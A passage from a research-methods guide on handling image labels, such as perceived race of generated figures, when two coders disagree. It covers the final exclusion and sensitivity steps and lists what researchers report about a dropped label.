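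6. If a label misses its cut-off, try only the repairs in the plan, such as extra coders, a merger or a correction from a reference sample. If they fail, exclude the label from all tests.
7. For the labels that pass, repeat each comparison with each coder's labels, with the labels both coders chose and with those either chose. Drop the comparison if the conclusion changes. Also drop it if something visible in the images, such as lighting, probably affects the coders' errors in one group more than in the other.
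8. Check whether a plain description survives for any excluded label. If it does, report it as a range.

### What to report about a dropped label

Readers need enough detail to judge the decision and, if they disagree with it, to redo the analysis. Researchers can put most of it in a supplement:

- the exact wording of the field, its categories and the instructions to coders
- the number of coders and of people labelled, and how many people each coder marked "unclear"
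- percent agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient with its interval, and the full table of one coder's labels against the other's
- the rule for exclusion, its date, and whether anyone had seen the results by group before applying it
- every repair the researchers tried, including those that failed
- each coder's overall distribution of labels, marked as unsuitable for testing
- the likely reasons for the disagreement, with a note on whether anyone tested them
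- a sentence in the abstract or the limitations section stating which question the study can no longer answer, such as whether the figures' race differed between the App and the API
- the individual labels and, where the law and licences allow, the images or videos, because a commercial generator may no longer exist when someone wants to code its output again
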